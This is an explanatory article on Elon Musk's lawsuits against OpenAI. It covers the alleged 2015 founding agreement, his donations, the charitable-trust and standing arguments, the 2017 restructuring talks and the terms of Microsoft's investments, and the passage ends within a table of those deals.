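# Musk v. OpenAI: the claim that OpenAI broke a founding nonprofit agreement

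## What was promised in 2015, what OpenAI became, and how the lawsuits began

Elon Musk claims that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, with whom he founded OpenAI in 2015, promised him an open, nonprofit laboratory that would develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity. He argues that the promise was legally binding and that they broke it when they turned OpenAI, now the maker of ChatGPT, toward profit. No court has decided whether he is right. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury in Oakland, California, unanimously found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was not bound by the verdict, agreed and dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, said Musk would appeal.

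Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, was OpenAI's co-chair and one of its largest early donors. Altman, the other co-chair, ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator at the time and has been OpenAI's chief executive since 2019. Brockman came from the payments company Stripe to be OpenAI's chief technology officer. Musk later added Microsoft, which began investing in OpenAI in 2019, as a defendant. He calls the promises of 2015 the "Founding Agreement", but no single signed document bears that title. He assembled it from emails, a corporate filing and a public announcement, so much depends on their exact wording.

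### The founding texts

Musk opened his first lawsuit with *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), which traced the agreement to an email Altman sent him on 25 May 2015. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before, and Altman wrote that if AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first. He suggested a project whose technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", with "startup-like compensation" for the staff if it worked. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

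On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", safety would be "a first-class requirement", and a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Musk replied, "Agree on all." This exchange comes closer to an offer and acceptance than anything else Musk cites. The passages he quoted from it cover nonprofit ownership and public benefit, but not open source.

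In November, Brockman wrote to Musk that he hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group", and Musk told him he would commit funding. In a timeline published on 13 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) dates Musk's doubts about the nonprofit form to the same month. Musk was suing OpenAI when it published this account, nine years after the events.

The formal text is the certificate of incorporation, which created OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit on 8 December 2015. Musk attached it to his complaint, and OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity regulator, includes the same text. Under its third article, the corporation's purpose is to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology "will benefit the public", and the corporation is to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".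 It "is not organized for the private gain of any person". The fifth article makes the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to these purposes and bars any of its income or assets from benefiting a director, an officer or any other private person. If OpenAI, Inc. dissolves, its remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose.

The certificate's commitments on public benefit and private gain are unqualified, but its commitment to open source is qualified by "seek to" and "when applicable", and it does not define when open-sourcing is applicable. It also does not mention Musk, donors, for-profit subsidiaries, licences or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-like ability across a wide range of tasks. Only the incorporator, Jonathan Levy, signed it. The bylaws gave the directors, acting as the corporation's members, the vote on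 amending the certificate and on disposing of substantially all the assets. While he sat on the board, Musk had such a vote as a director, not as a donor.

Three days after the filing, OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit research company whose work would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and whose aim was "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". The announcement again promised less openness than its reputation suggests. Researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", any patents would be "shared with the world", and OpenAI expected to work with companies to research and deploy new technologies. In a same-day copy in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, the founders hoped that AI would be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely", but the current page on OpenAI's website has only "as possible". The original wording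 made safety a limit on sharing from the first day, which if anything helps OpenAI.

OpenAI made its firmest statement on openness in 2016, when it applied to the US tax authority for charitable status. It said it "will regularly release its research results" and share its software under open-source licences, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. In the same application, OpenAI said it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed.

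In his complaint, Musk defined the Founding Agreement as having two terms. OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity's benefit, not for a company maximizing shareholder profit, and it would be open-source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations". Under this definition, safety is the only permitted reason for secrecy, which is stricter than what the certificate or the announcement says.

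### Musk's gifts

Musk's money matters legally because a gift made for a specific purpose can create a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use the given property for a stated charitable purpose. Lawyers call the person whose gift creates a trust its settlor. To be a settlor, Musk had to have given OpenAI property on terms that specified the charitable purpose it was for.

Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, put Musk's gifts at about $38 million. (Summary judgment is a ruling without trial, available only when no important fact is in real dispute.) Rent on OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020 accounted for $12.7 million. The rest, about $25 million, came mostly or wholly in quarterly payments of $5 million during 2016 and 2017. Musk kept paying the rent after he left the board, and his last payment is dated 14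 September 2020.

Little of this money went directly from Musk to OpenAI. Until OpenAI received its own tax exemption in November 2016, he gave through YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator that acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, accepting donations on its behalf. After that he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, accounts in which a sponsoring charity owns the money and the donor may recommend where it goes. Neither side could identify a case in which an intermediary had failed to pass on Musk's money as he asked, but OpenAI later argued that giving through intermediaries had ended his legal tie to the money.

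Earlier filings and news reports give figures higher than the court's $38 million. These come from Musk's complaint, which claimed "more than $44 million", and from a reply that OpenAI (2024) published on 5 March 2024, which listed "less than $45M from Elon" and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI's figure is an upper limit, so it is consistent with either total. Musk's figure conflicts with the court's, and his yearly breakdown shows roughly where. He listed over $15 million for 2016, nearly $20 million for 2017, and about $3.5 million for each of the next two years, which leaves about $2 million for 2020. The amounts from 2018 on total about $9 million, close to the "just under $10 million" in rent that Gonzalez Rogers counted after Musk's resignation. The gap of about $6 million therefore lies in 2016 and 2017, though it is unclear what it consisted of. The $38 million figure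 is better because it comes from payment records and from facts that neither side disputed by January 2026.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI has had three main forms. It began in December 2015 solely as a nonprofit. Musk resigned from its board on 20 February 2018, after the founders had quarrelled over whether to create a for-profit arm and who would control it. He agreed to "continue to donate and advise".

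On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a set maximum, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The partnership had legally existed since September 2018, at first as SummerSafe, L.P. The nonprofit ran it through a wholly owned management company that served as its general partner. OpenAI warned prospective investors that the mission took precedence over profit and that they would be wise to regard their investment "in the spirit of a donation". By January 2023 a successor, OpenAI Global, LLC, had replaced the partnership as the vehicle for outside investment.

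OpenAI has had its present form since 28 October 2025. *Our structure* describes a for-profit public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as commercial success. The original nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation. The state officials who supervise charities had to accept the change, and under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), dated the day before, the nonprofit keeps control of the new corporation. OpenAI maintains that the nonprofit has always governed the for-profit side, but Musk's lawyers told the jury that the nonprofit had been a "shell" since 2019.

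### The suit in state court

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024, in San Francisco Superior Court. He named Altman, Brockman and eight OpenAI entities as defendants, and left Microsoft out. He brought five claims:

- breach of contract;
- promissory estoppel, which can make a promise enforceable without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and lost by doing so;
- breach of fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that a person owes when handling something on another's behalf;
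- unfair business practices, for soliciting donations under false pretences;
- an accounting, meaning an order to show where the money went.

Musk placed the breach in 2023, although by then the for-profit arm was four years old and OpenAI had already licensed its GPT-3 language model exclusively to Microsoft, in September 2020. In the complaint, he said he did not count the GPT-3 licence as the breach because OpenAI had published a detailed paper on the model and the licence covered only technology short of AGI. He argued that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was different because OpenAI kept its design secret and charged for access, and Microsoft built it into its own products. He also objected to Microsoft's observer seat on the nonprofit's board.

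The complaint's boldest claim was that GPT-4 already was AGI. Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so Musk argued that Microsoft had no right to GPT-4. He said that GPT-4 reasoned better than the average human, and cited its scores in the 90th percentile on the bar exam for lawyers, in the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE (a graduate admissions test), and of 77% on an advanced sommelier exam. He also noted that Microsoft's own researchers had written that it could reasonably be viewed as an early version of AGI. Under the licence, the nonprofit's board decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but Musk alleged that Altman and Microsoft had hand-picked a new board after the old one fired Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days. Musk therefore asked the court to declare that GPT-4 was AGI, and to rule likewise on Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project.

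The evidence for this was thin. The Microsoft researchers called GPT-4 an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI, and the complaint quotes those words in full. The complaint also includes OpenAI's own definition of AGI, a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and exam results do not show that GPT-4 meets it.

Musk also made a broader argument that did not depend on how GPT-4 was classified. He compared OpenAI to a charity that raises money to protect the Amazon rainforest and then uses it to set up a logging company. He estimated that donors to a nonprofit recover about half of each dollar through lower taxes. If founders could later move the results into a business and still collect the profits, he argued, every sensible start-up would begin as a nonprofit. He asked the court to order OpenAI to keep making its research public, to bar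 the defendants from using the nonprofit's assets for private gain, and to award restitution and damages. He promised to give any damages to charity.

OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in a March filing (Fortune, 2024). When the court assigned the case to Judge Ethan Schulman in April, Musk's lawyers moved to replace him under a California rule that lets a party object to a judge on a sworn statement of prejudice (Musk, *Plaintiff Elon Musk's Motion for Peremptory Challenge to Judge Ethan P. Schulman*, 2024). Musk dropped the case on 11 June 2024, before any ruling on its substance. His lawyers gave no reason, and a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss the suit was due the next day (Malay Mail, *Elon Musk withdraws lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2024). He withdrew it "without prejudice" (Bloomberg Law, *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman*,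 2024), which left him free to sue again.

### The federal suit

He did so on 5 August 2024, in the federal court for the Northern District of California, where the case went to Gonzalez Rogers. On 14 November he added Microsoft as a defendant. The new suit put more emphasis on charity and deceit than on contract. By January 2026 the claims awaiting trial against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI were breach of charitable trust, two forms of fraud, and unjust enrichment. An unjust enrichment claim seeks to recover a benefit that another party unfairly kept, and it does not require a contract. Musk's only remaining claim against Microsoft was that it had knowingly helped the others breach their duties.

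Unlike an ordinary contract suit, a suit over a charity raises the problem of standing, the right to bring a particular claim before a court. For a long time, only the state's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. Musk also had to sue within the time limit set by the statute of limitations. Under the discovery rule, that period starts when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the wrong. Musk maintained that he had discovered it only in 2023, when OpenAI announced a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had suspected it in 2017, and that Altman had sent him the terms of the for-profit company in 2018.

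## Whether the 2015 promises formed an enforceable agreement

Courts enforce a promise only if it takes a form that the law recognises, and Musk tried several. He first argued that the 2015 promises formed a contract. By the time the case reached a jury, the judge had dismissed some of his contract and fraud claims and Musk had dropped the rest, so he relied mainly on the law of charitable gifts.

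### The contract claim

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance, something given in exchange by each side, and terms definite enough for a court to tell what each side owes. On Musk's account, Altman offered a nonprofit laboratory in the emails of 2015, and Musk accepted and kept his side of the deal by giving money and recruiting staff, including Ilya Sutskever, who became chief scientist. Musk argued that the certificate of incorporation recorded an agreement the founders had already made, and was not itself the contract. He also argued that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI later reaffirmed that agreement to him several times.

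The claim that the promises formed an enforceable agreement is weakest on definiteness. Musk's reply, "Agree on all", reads like an acceptance, but the passages he quoted from the plan he was answering don't say how much he would give or over what period. They also don't say whether a nonprofit could own a profit-making company, the issue the founders later fell out over. OpenAI, Inc. could not have agreed to anything in June 2015 because it did not exist until that December.

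OpenAI's lawyers denied that any founding agreement existed. In March 2024 they told the state court that the Founding Agreement was "make-believe", Local News Matters reported. After Musk sued again in federal court, they mocked the "carcass of the 'Founding Agreement'", which they said he had "lowercased and shunted to the back of the complaint", according to Fortune (2024).

On 1 May 2025, the federal court ruled on OpenAI's motion to dismiss the contract claims. On such a motion, the judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. California law distinguishes an express contract, which the parties state in words, from an implied-in-fact contract, which they show by their conduct. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) noted that both sides agreed no single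 document was a contract. Musk argued that emails from 2015 to 2019 together formed an express contract, but she disagreed and dismissed that claim without permission to amend it. She allowed the implied contract claim to proceed because Musk had alleged conduct that could show a contract, along with his own performance, a breach and harm.

Both rulings are a few sentences long. Gonzalez Rogers did not analyze the emails or say which element they lacked, so her order gives little guidance on whether better-worded emails would have been enough. Her implied contract ruling did not find that a contract existed, because Musk only had to allege one.

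The judge's reasons for dismissing a different claim, false advertising, are more informative about what Musk relied on. By his own account, he agreed in June 2015 to commit funding, six months before OpenAI's public announcement, and his exhibits showed that he had helped write the announcement. The announcement could not have persuaded him to make that commitment, though it is still evidence of what the founders intended.

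### Unjust enrichment in place of a contract

Gonzalez Rogers required Musk to choose between overlapping claims. On 9 October 2025 he chose unjust enrichment and gave up implied contract, so no contract claim reached trial. Eight days later OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment on the remaining claims. Its lawyers wrote that Musk had "jettisoned" his lead claim after failing to support it under oath, but the public copy of their motion omits the testimony. The choice helped Musk because he no longer had to prove the terms of a contract, but it also ended one of his claims against Microsoft, for interfering with a contract, as he conceded at a hearing in January 2026.

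Musk's new claim, unjust enrichment, still relied on the alleged agreement. Unjust enrichment is also called quasi-contract because the court imposes a duty to repay as if there had been a contract. The claimant must ordinarily show that the other party obtained the benefit by mistake, fraud, coercion or request. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued on 15 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers described Musk's theory as based on an implied agreement whose terms OpenAI had failed to keep.

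OpenAI objected that quasi-contract requires both sides to have expected payment, and that a donor expects none. It cited *Coleman v. Frontier Mission Fellowship*, an unpublished 2023 California appellate decision. The claimant in that case said he had donated his services on condition that a university keep a campus permanently, and the court refused to treat the broken condition as a quasi-contract. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the rule about expected payment applies to claims for services, and Musk's claim did not concern services. Her reasoning distinguishes *Coleman*, although she did not discuss the case. It does not fully answer OpenAI's broader point that a donor who complains of a broken condition is really trying to enforce the terms of a gift.

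Musk could win on fraud without an enforceable agreement. In California, a person who makes a promise without intending to keep it has misstated a fact, and can be liable even if the promise is unenforceable as a contract. Musk relied on assurances from Altman and Brockman in 2017 and early 2018 that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence to send the claim to a jury. But on 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, she granted his request to drop the fraud claims and "streamline" the case (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Of his 26 claims, those that went to trial were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, and aiding the breach of trust against Microsoft.

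### General and specific gifts

A charitable trust does not require a bargain. Under *City of Palm Springs v. Living Desert Reserve*, a 1999 California appellate decision, a charitable trust has three elements: the settlor must show an intention to create a trust, there must be property to hold in it, and its purpose must be charitable.

Musk counted his roughly $38 million in donations as trust property, along with his time, expertise and reputation. OpenAI replied that skill and labour are not property and so cannot be held in trust. Musk's contributions also included some Tesla cars, which, according to OpenAI, went as bonuses to the four employees he had named. The cars are the clearest example of a gift with instructions, and Musk offered no evidence that OpenAI had departed from those instructions.

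Both sides accepted that Musk's money was a charitable gift but disagreed about whether he gave it for a specific purpose. Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for specific purposes but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Her example of a gift for specific purposes was "a gift to a hospital to support ...", according to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*.

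Suppose a donor gives a hospital $1 million for research on one disease. If the hospital builds a car park with the money instead, it breaches the trust, even if the car park is useful to patients. If the donor sets no terms for the gift, the hospital's directors may spend it on research, nurses or a car park, as long as they act within the hospital's charitable mission.

Musk testified that he attached two terms to his gifts: OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and it would be open source. OpenAI answered that these terms only repeated its own founding documents, which limit the use of every gift it receives. If repeating them were enough, any donor to a charity could claim to have created a trust. OpenAI also pointed out that its tax filings and audited accounts reported no gifts with donor restrictions, and that Musk had access to them and did not object.

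Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument that a condition on a gift must go beyond the charity's mission. She relied on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, one of the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, which courts often follow although they are not legislation. Under the Restatement, a gift to a hospital or university "to support medical research" creates a trust, even though research is already central to a research hospital's work. She saw no difference between that gift and one made on the condition that a nonprofit, open-source organisation remain nonprofit and open-source.

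The comparison fits Musk's open-source term better than his nonprofit term. A research hospital also treats patients, so a gift for research limits the money to one of the hospital's activities. A promise to stay a nonprofit restricts the form of the whole organisation, not how it spends the money. The open-source term, as Musk defined it, was stricter than the certificate, but it does not appear in the June 2015 emails he quoted. The example Gonzalez Rogers gave the jury, research on a *particular* disease, was narrower than the one in her January order and made OpenAI's argument easier to make.

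A condition on a gift can matter even if it only repeats the recipient's mission, because the mission may change. In April 2020 OpenAI amended its certificate of incorporation, replacing the aim to "open source" its technology with an aim to "distribute" it for the public benefit. If Musk had attached an open-source condition to his earlier gifts, the amendment alone would not have removed it.

Musk set his most explicit written condition on 20 September 2017, when he told the other founders that he would "no longer fund OpenAI until you have made a firm commitment to stay" with the nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But according to OpenAI, Musk had already stopped his large donations in August. His later payments were mostly or entirely for office rent, so the email is much better evidence of terms on the rent than on the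 roughly $25 million he had already given. For the earlier money, Musk needed the jury to find that he had set the same terms from the start.

### Whether a donor may sue

In *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953), the California Supreme Court treated all the assets of a purely charitable corporation as subject to a trust for the purposes declared in its articles of incorporation. OpenAI cited the case to show that such limits are general and not particular to Musk. The case also suggests that OpenAI's assets were bound to its charitable purposes whether or not Musk attached conditions. If so, much of the dispute is about who may enforce those limits.

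At one time, only the attorney general could sue to enforce a charitable trust in California. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), the state's Supreme Court also allowed suits by trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest" in the trust. The court saw practical difficulties in relying on the attorney general for all enforcement, but it wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public. Both sides in Musk's case quoted *Holt*. Gonzalez Rogers cited its remark that donors who direct their gifts to certain charitable purposes have an interest in the trust, though she acknowledged that the remark was not binding. OpenAI cited a passage requiring a "definite interest in the property", such as a right to get it back (a reversionary interest), which Musk had disclaimed.

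Musk's best precedent was *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). A donor had endowed a professorship in cardiothoracic surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and sued, alleging that UCLA had not filled it with a qualified person. The California Court of Appeal let the donor sue. OpenAI argued that the donor had standing only because the gift agreement contained a reversion, a right to get the gift back. Judge Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that if UCLA broke the conditions, the money would go to another medical school, not back to the donor. Her reading fits the facts better, but some courts have read the law as OpenAI did. OpenAI cited two federal district court decisions that interpret *L.B. Research* narrowly. It also cited a 2007 California appeal decision, *Patton v. Sherwood*, for the rule that a settlor (the person who creates a trust)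 cannot sue without a reversion. Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss any of the three decisions.

She put more weight on a change in the Restatement. The Second Restatement, of 1959, expressly barred suits "by the settlor or his heirs", but the provision that replaced it in 2012, in the Third Restatement, allows a suit "by a settlor". Its official comments justify this by society's interest in honouring donors' reasonable expectations and in better enforcement of charitable trusts, and acknowledge that the new rule departs from traditional doctrine.

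OpenAI argued that no California court had adopted the change, and that a federal judge must apply state law as it stands. Gonzalez Rogers replied that *Holt* had made the Second Restatement part of California law and that the state's courts now consult the Third Restatement as its update. She cited *Autonomous Region of Narcotics Anonymous* (2022), in which a California appeal court used the updated provision. But as OpenAI noted, that case concerned possible beneficiaries of a trust, not a settlor. Her prediction of what California's courts would do is reasonable, but she cited no California decision that directly applies the new rule to a settlor.

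OpenAI also relied on two legal scholars. Iris Goodwin wrote in 2005 that nearly all modern American authorities "deny a donor standing to enforce a restricted gift to public charity" unless the donor expressly kept a reversion. This is strong evidence of the traditional rule, though it predates the 2012 provision. Evelyn Brody wrote in 2007 that the Third Restatement covers restricted gifts to charitable corporations but not gifts for their general purposes. Her point leaves room for some donors to sue, so the question is still whether Musk's gifts were for a specific purpose.

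Section 5142 of the California Corporations Code gave Musk another possible basis for suing. It lets certain people sue over a charity's assets, including anyone with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in them. OpenAI argued that the section does not cover a Delaware corporation, and that Musk could hardly claim a contractual interest after abandoning his contract claim. Gonzalez Rogers applied the section anyway, because OpenAI has its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets in California. She found that Musk qualified through his special interest in the trust and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest".

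### Gifts through intermediaries

OpenAI argued that even if donors can sue, Musk was not the donor, because YC.org and the Vanguard and Fidelity funds had owned the money before OpenAI did. Donors get an immediate tax deduction for gifts to such intermediaries because they give up control, and a donor-advised fund has no legal duty to follow donors' advice. OpenAI therefore argued that the intermediaries were the settlors, and that there was no evidence they had placed conditions on the money they passed to OpenAI.

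OpenAI's main precedent was *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022). Philip Pinkert had given money to a donor-advised fund and sued its sponsor over excessive fees. The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, held that he lacked standing under Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal courts to claimants who have suffered an injury of their own. Gonzalez Rogers gave three reasons why Musk's case was different:

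- Musk was suing the charity that received the money for breaking the terms of his gift, not suing the fund over its fees.
- He relied on a right he had kept and used, the right to advise the fund to give to OpenAI.
- The trial court in *Pinkert* had itself distinguished that case from one in which a donor sues to enforce a restricted gift.

She added that OpenAI's rule would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. OpenAI said no court had ever let a donor to such a fund sue the charity that the fund later supported.

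Gonzalez Rogers answered *Pinkert* well, but she did not fully explain how Musk's conditions came to apply to OpenAI. If he could not bind Vanguard or Fidelity, it is unclear how he could restrict money that they owned and gave away. Possibly he could because he had told OpenAI his terms directly and OpenAI accepted the money knowing that it came at his request, but she did not spell this out. She addressed OpenAI's argument that the funds were the settlors only in a footnote, where she wrote that Musk was the settlor because he had created the trust.

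### The question left for the jury

The January order settled Musk's standing in the trial court, but not whether there was a trust. On a motion for summary judgment, the judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion, here Musk. Gonzalez Rogers found a "genuine dispute of material fact" over whether he had attached his two terms, which means a reasonable jury could have found for either side. She had called the question a toss-up in March 2025. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford took the March ruling to mean "that there might well be a charitable trust", according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025).

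Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the defence again argued at trial that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a trust. The jurors did not have to decide this because they found that Musk had sued too late, so they needed to answer only two of the eight questions on their verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026).

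## Whether OpenAI broke the promises, and whether Musk wanted a for-profit too

Even if Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, he had to prove that OpenAI broke the trust's terms. The jurors heard 11 days of testimony but did not decide that question either. The dispute was largely about two periods. In 2017, Musk himself negotiated to turn the laboratory into a company, and from 2019 to 2023, OpenAI built a for-profit arm with Microsoft's money.

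### The negotiations of 2017

The founders began to doubt the nonprofit form because of the cost of computing. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, within a month or two. In July he put the cost of the next expansion at up to $18 million over a year, and guessed that AGI would take under $10 billion in hardware. Donors could cover the expansion, but probably not hardware costing close to $10 billion. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI put its charitable income for 2016 to 2020 at about $133 million.

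Musk agreed that the form might have to change. The emails that OpenAI published in December 2024 show him suggesting "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" as early as November 2015. (A C corp is an ordinary American business corporation.) In July 2017 Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's employee and link to OpenAI, that Musk had said in a meeting that the nonprofit was right early on but might not be now. In August, after OpenAI's software beat leading players of the video game Dota 2, Musk wrote that it was time for "the next step for OpenAI".

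They then bargained over shares and board seats. Zilis wrote that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60 percent of the equity. OpenAI says he also wanted to be chief executive. On 13 September he proposed that the investors in his round appoint four directors and the other founders three, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". OpenAI's commentary ends the quotation there, but Musk went on to write that "this will change quickly". He expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of 16. Two days later his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the venture, called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

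On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman backed away from the plan, writing that it gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and admitted that the prospect of financial return had driven their own decisions. Musk replied nine minutes later with his ultimatum on funding, telling them to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" and that his earlier for-profit terms were "no longer on the table". Altman and Brockman then sent their assurances, Brockman's through Zilis.

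Musk next proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. On 31 January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought the way out was either a major expansion of OpenAI, which would need far more donations, or a major expansion of Tesla's AI work. Days later he forwarded an email, which OpenAI disclosed in March 2024, suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and called it "exactly right". The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

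The Tesla proposal is hard to reconcile with Musk's later case, because it would have tied a charity's research to a publicly traded carmaker. Sutskever and Brockman had already warned him in September that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not fit OpenAI's mission. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said Musk's side had avoided the subject because it "hurts his ego and his case", according to Courthouse News' *Rhetoric, accusations pepper close of Musk-Altman courtroom slugfest*.

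### What the negotiations prove

Musk would have accepted a for-profit on certain terms, but the others turned those terms down and he withdrew them. The emails therefore do not show that he released OpenAI from any condition on his gifts. Similarly, if a landlord offers to allow subletting at a higher rent and the tenant refuses, the lease still forbids subletting.

The 2017 messages that OpenAI has published weaken the claim that Musk's donations came with a condition. In them, nobody treats the money he had already given as an obstacle to a for-profit. Musk came closest on 20 September, when he complained of "providing free funding for you to create a startup". The messages are not conclusive, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish.

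Notes of a call in September 2017 damage his case more. His lawyers quoted them to show he had insisted that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", and Gonzalez Rogers repeated the quotation in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The next day, OpenAI published a longer extract in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In it Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is a "B-corp or C-corp or something". ("B-corp" was the founders' term for a public benefit corporation.) He adds that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". That is close to OpenAI's structure today, so Musk is left arguing mainly about how much of the nonprofit survived.

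Musk's better evidence of a condition dates from 2015. At trial his lawyers produced text messages in which Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk answered that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction", Law360 reported. Weeks later Altman proposed a "pure play" nonprofit. The exchange shows that the organization's form mattered to Musk before he donated. Eddy told the jury that no testimony or document showed any restriction on his donations. The texts don't quite refute her, since a donor can choose a charity for its form without making that form a condition of the gift.

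### Brockman's notes

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes, which they call a diary, in the pre-trial exchange of evidence. In September 2017 Brockman described the moment as "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November he recorded that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He went on:

- They "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".
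- Turning OpenAI into a for-profit would mean a nasty fight, and Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him".
- It would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

Gonzalez Rogers held that a jury could read these notes as evidence of an intent to deceive. OpenAI says Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever in October to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time, and agreeing not to poach staff. They never accepted, and OpenAI reads the notes as Brockman explaining to himself why he could not honestly do so. The next line of the notes supports OpenAI's reading: "statement must be, right now we have these concerns". The judge's summary also said that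 a statement of commitment would be "a lie", omitting Brockman's condition that a for-profit follow within three months.

OpenAI's reading explains that sentence well but the other evidence less well. Brockman had already assured Musk that he would like to continue with the nonprofit. He then privately ranked a for-profit first, ahead of a well-funded nonprofit and of quitting, but in January 2018 he still told Musk that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit". OpenAI maintains that Musk and his staff knew of Brockman's preference. The published extracts show Zilis asking how a nonprofit could raise billions, but they do not show anyone telling Musk which option Brockman preferred. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk resigned, Altman sent Microsoft plans for "a new commercial venture".

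The notes mattered most to the fraud claim, which Musk dropped just before trial. They are weaker evidence for the breach of trust claim, because the terms of a gift do not depend on what its recipient privately wanted. The notes mainly show that Brockman thought it would be wrong to convert OpenAI without Musk.

### The transfer out of the nonprofit and the profit cap

Musk testified that he had not seen Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 investments as a problem, but that with the 2023 deal the defendants "looted the museum", Local News Matters reported. This testimony helped him argue that he had sued in time, but it weakened his claim of breach, because OpenAI had moved its staff, set its profit cap and begun exclusive licensing well before 2023.

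After creating the for-profit arm in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into it. The nonprofit received an equity stake in return and kept formal control. Gonzalez Rogers saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer. Exchanging assets for shares need not harm a charity if the shares are worth as much as the assets, so the fairness of this exchange depended partly on how much profit investors could take before the nonprofit received any.

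OpenAI's corporate witness testified that the cap on investors' returns was "north of $250 billion", and that investors had to reach it before the nonprofit shared in the residual returns. Musk called the cap "illusory". Altman had told Musk in March 2019 that investors were "clear that they should never expect a profit", and Gonzalez Rogers found no sign that Altman had given him the figure. In a text to Musk in October 2022, Altman defended the structure as the only way he could see to raise enough capital and still "give the AGI to humanity". He pointed out that it let the board cancel all equity if safety required it, which is a real safeguard on paper but doesn't lower the cap.

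### The Microsoft investments

Microsoft's three main deals set limits on its returns and gave it rights over OpenAI's technology. Gonzalez Rogers set out the terms in her January order:

| Date | Investment | Limit on Microsoft's return | Technology and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Microsoft builds a supercomputer and is the exclusive cloud supplier; it gets an exclusive one-year licence to sell one model, which OpenAI may not open-source during that year |
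| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | More supercomputing; wider rights to commercialise the technology |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | More supercomputing; wider intellectual property rights again |
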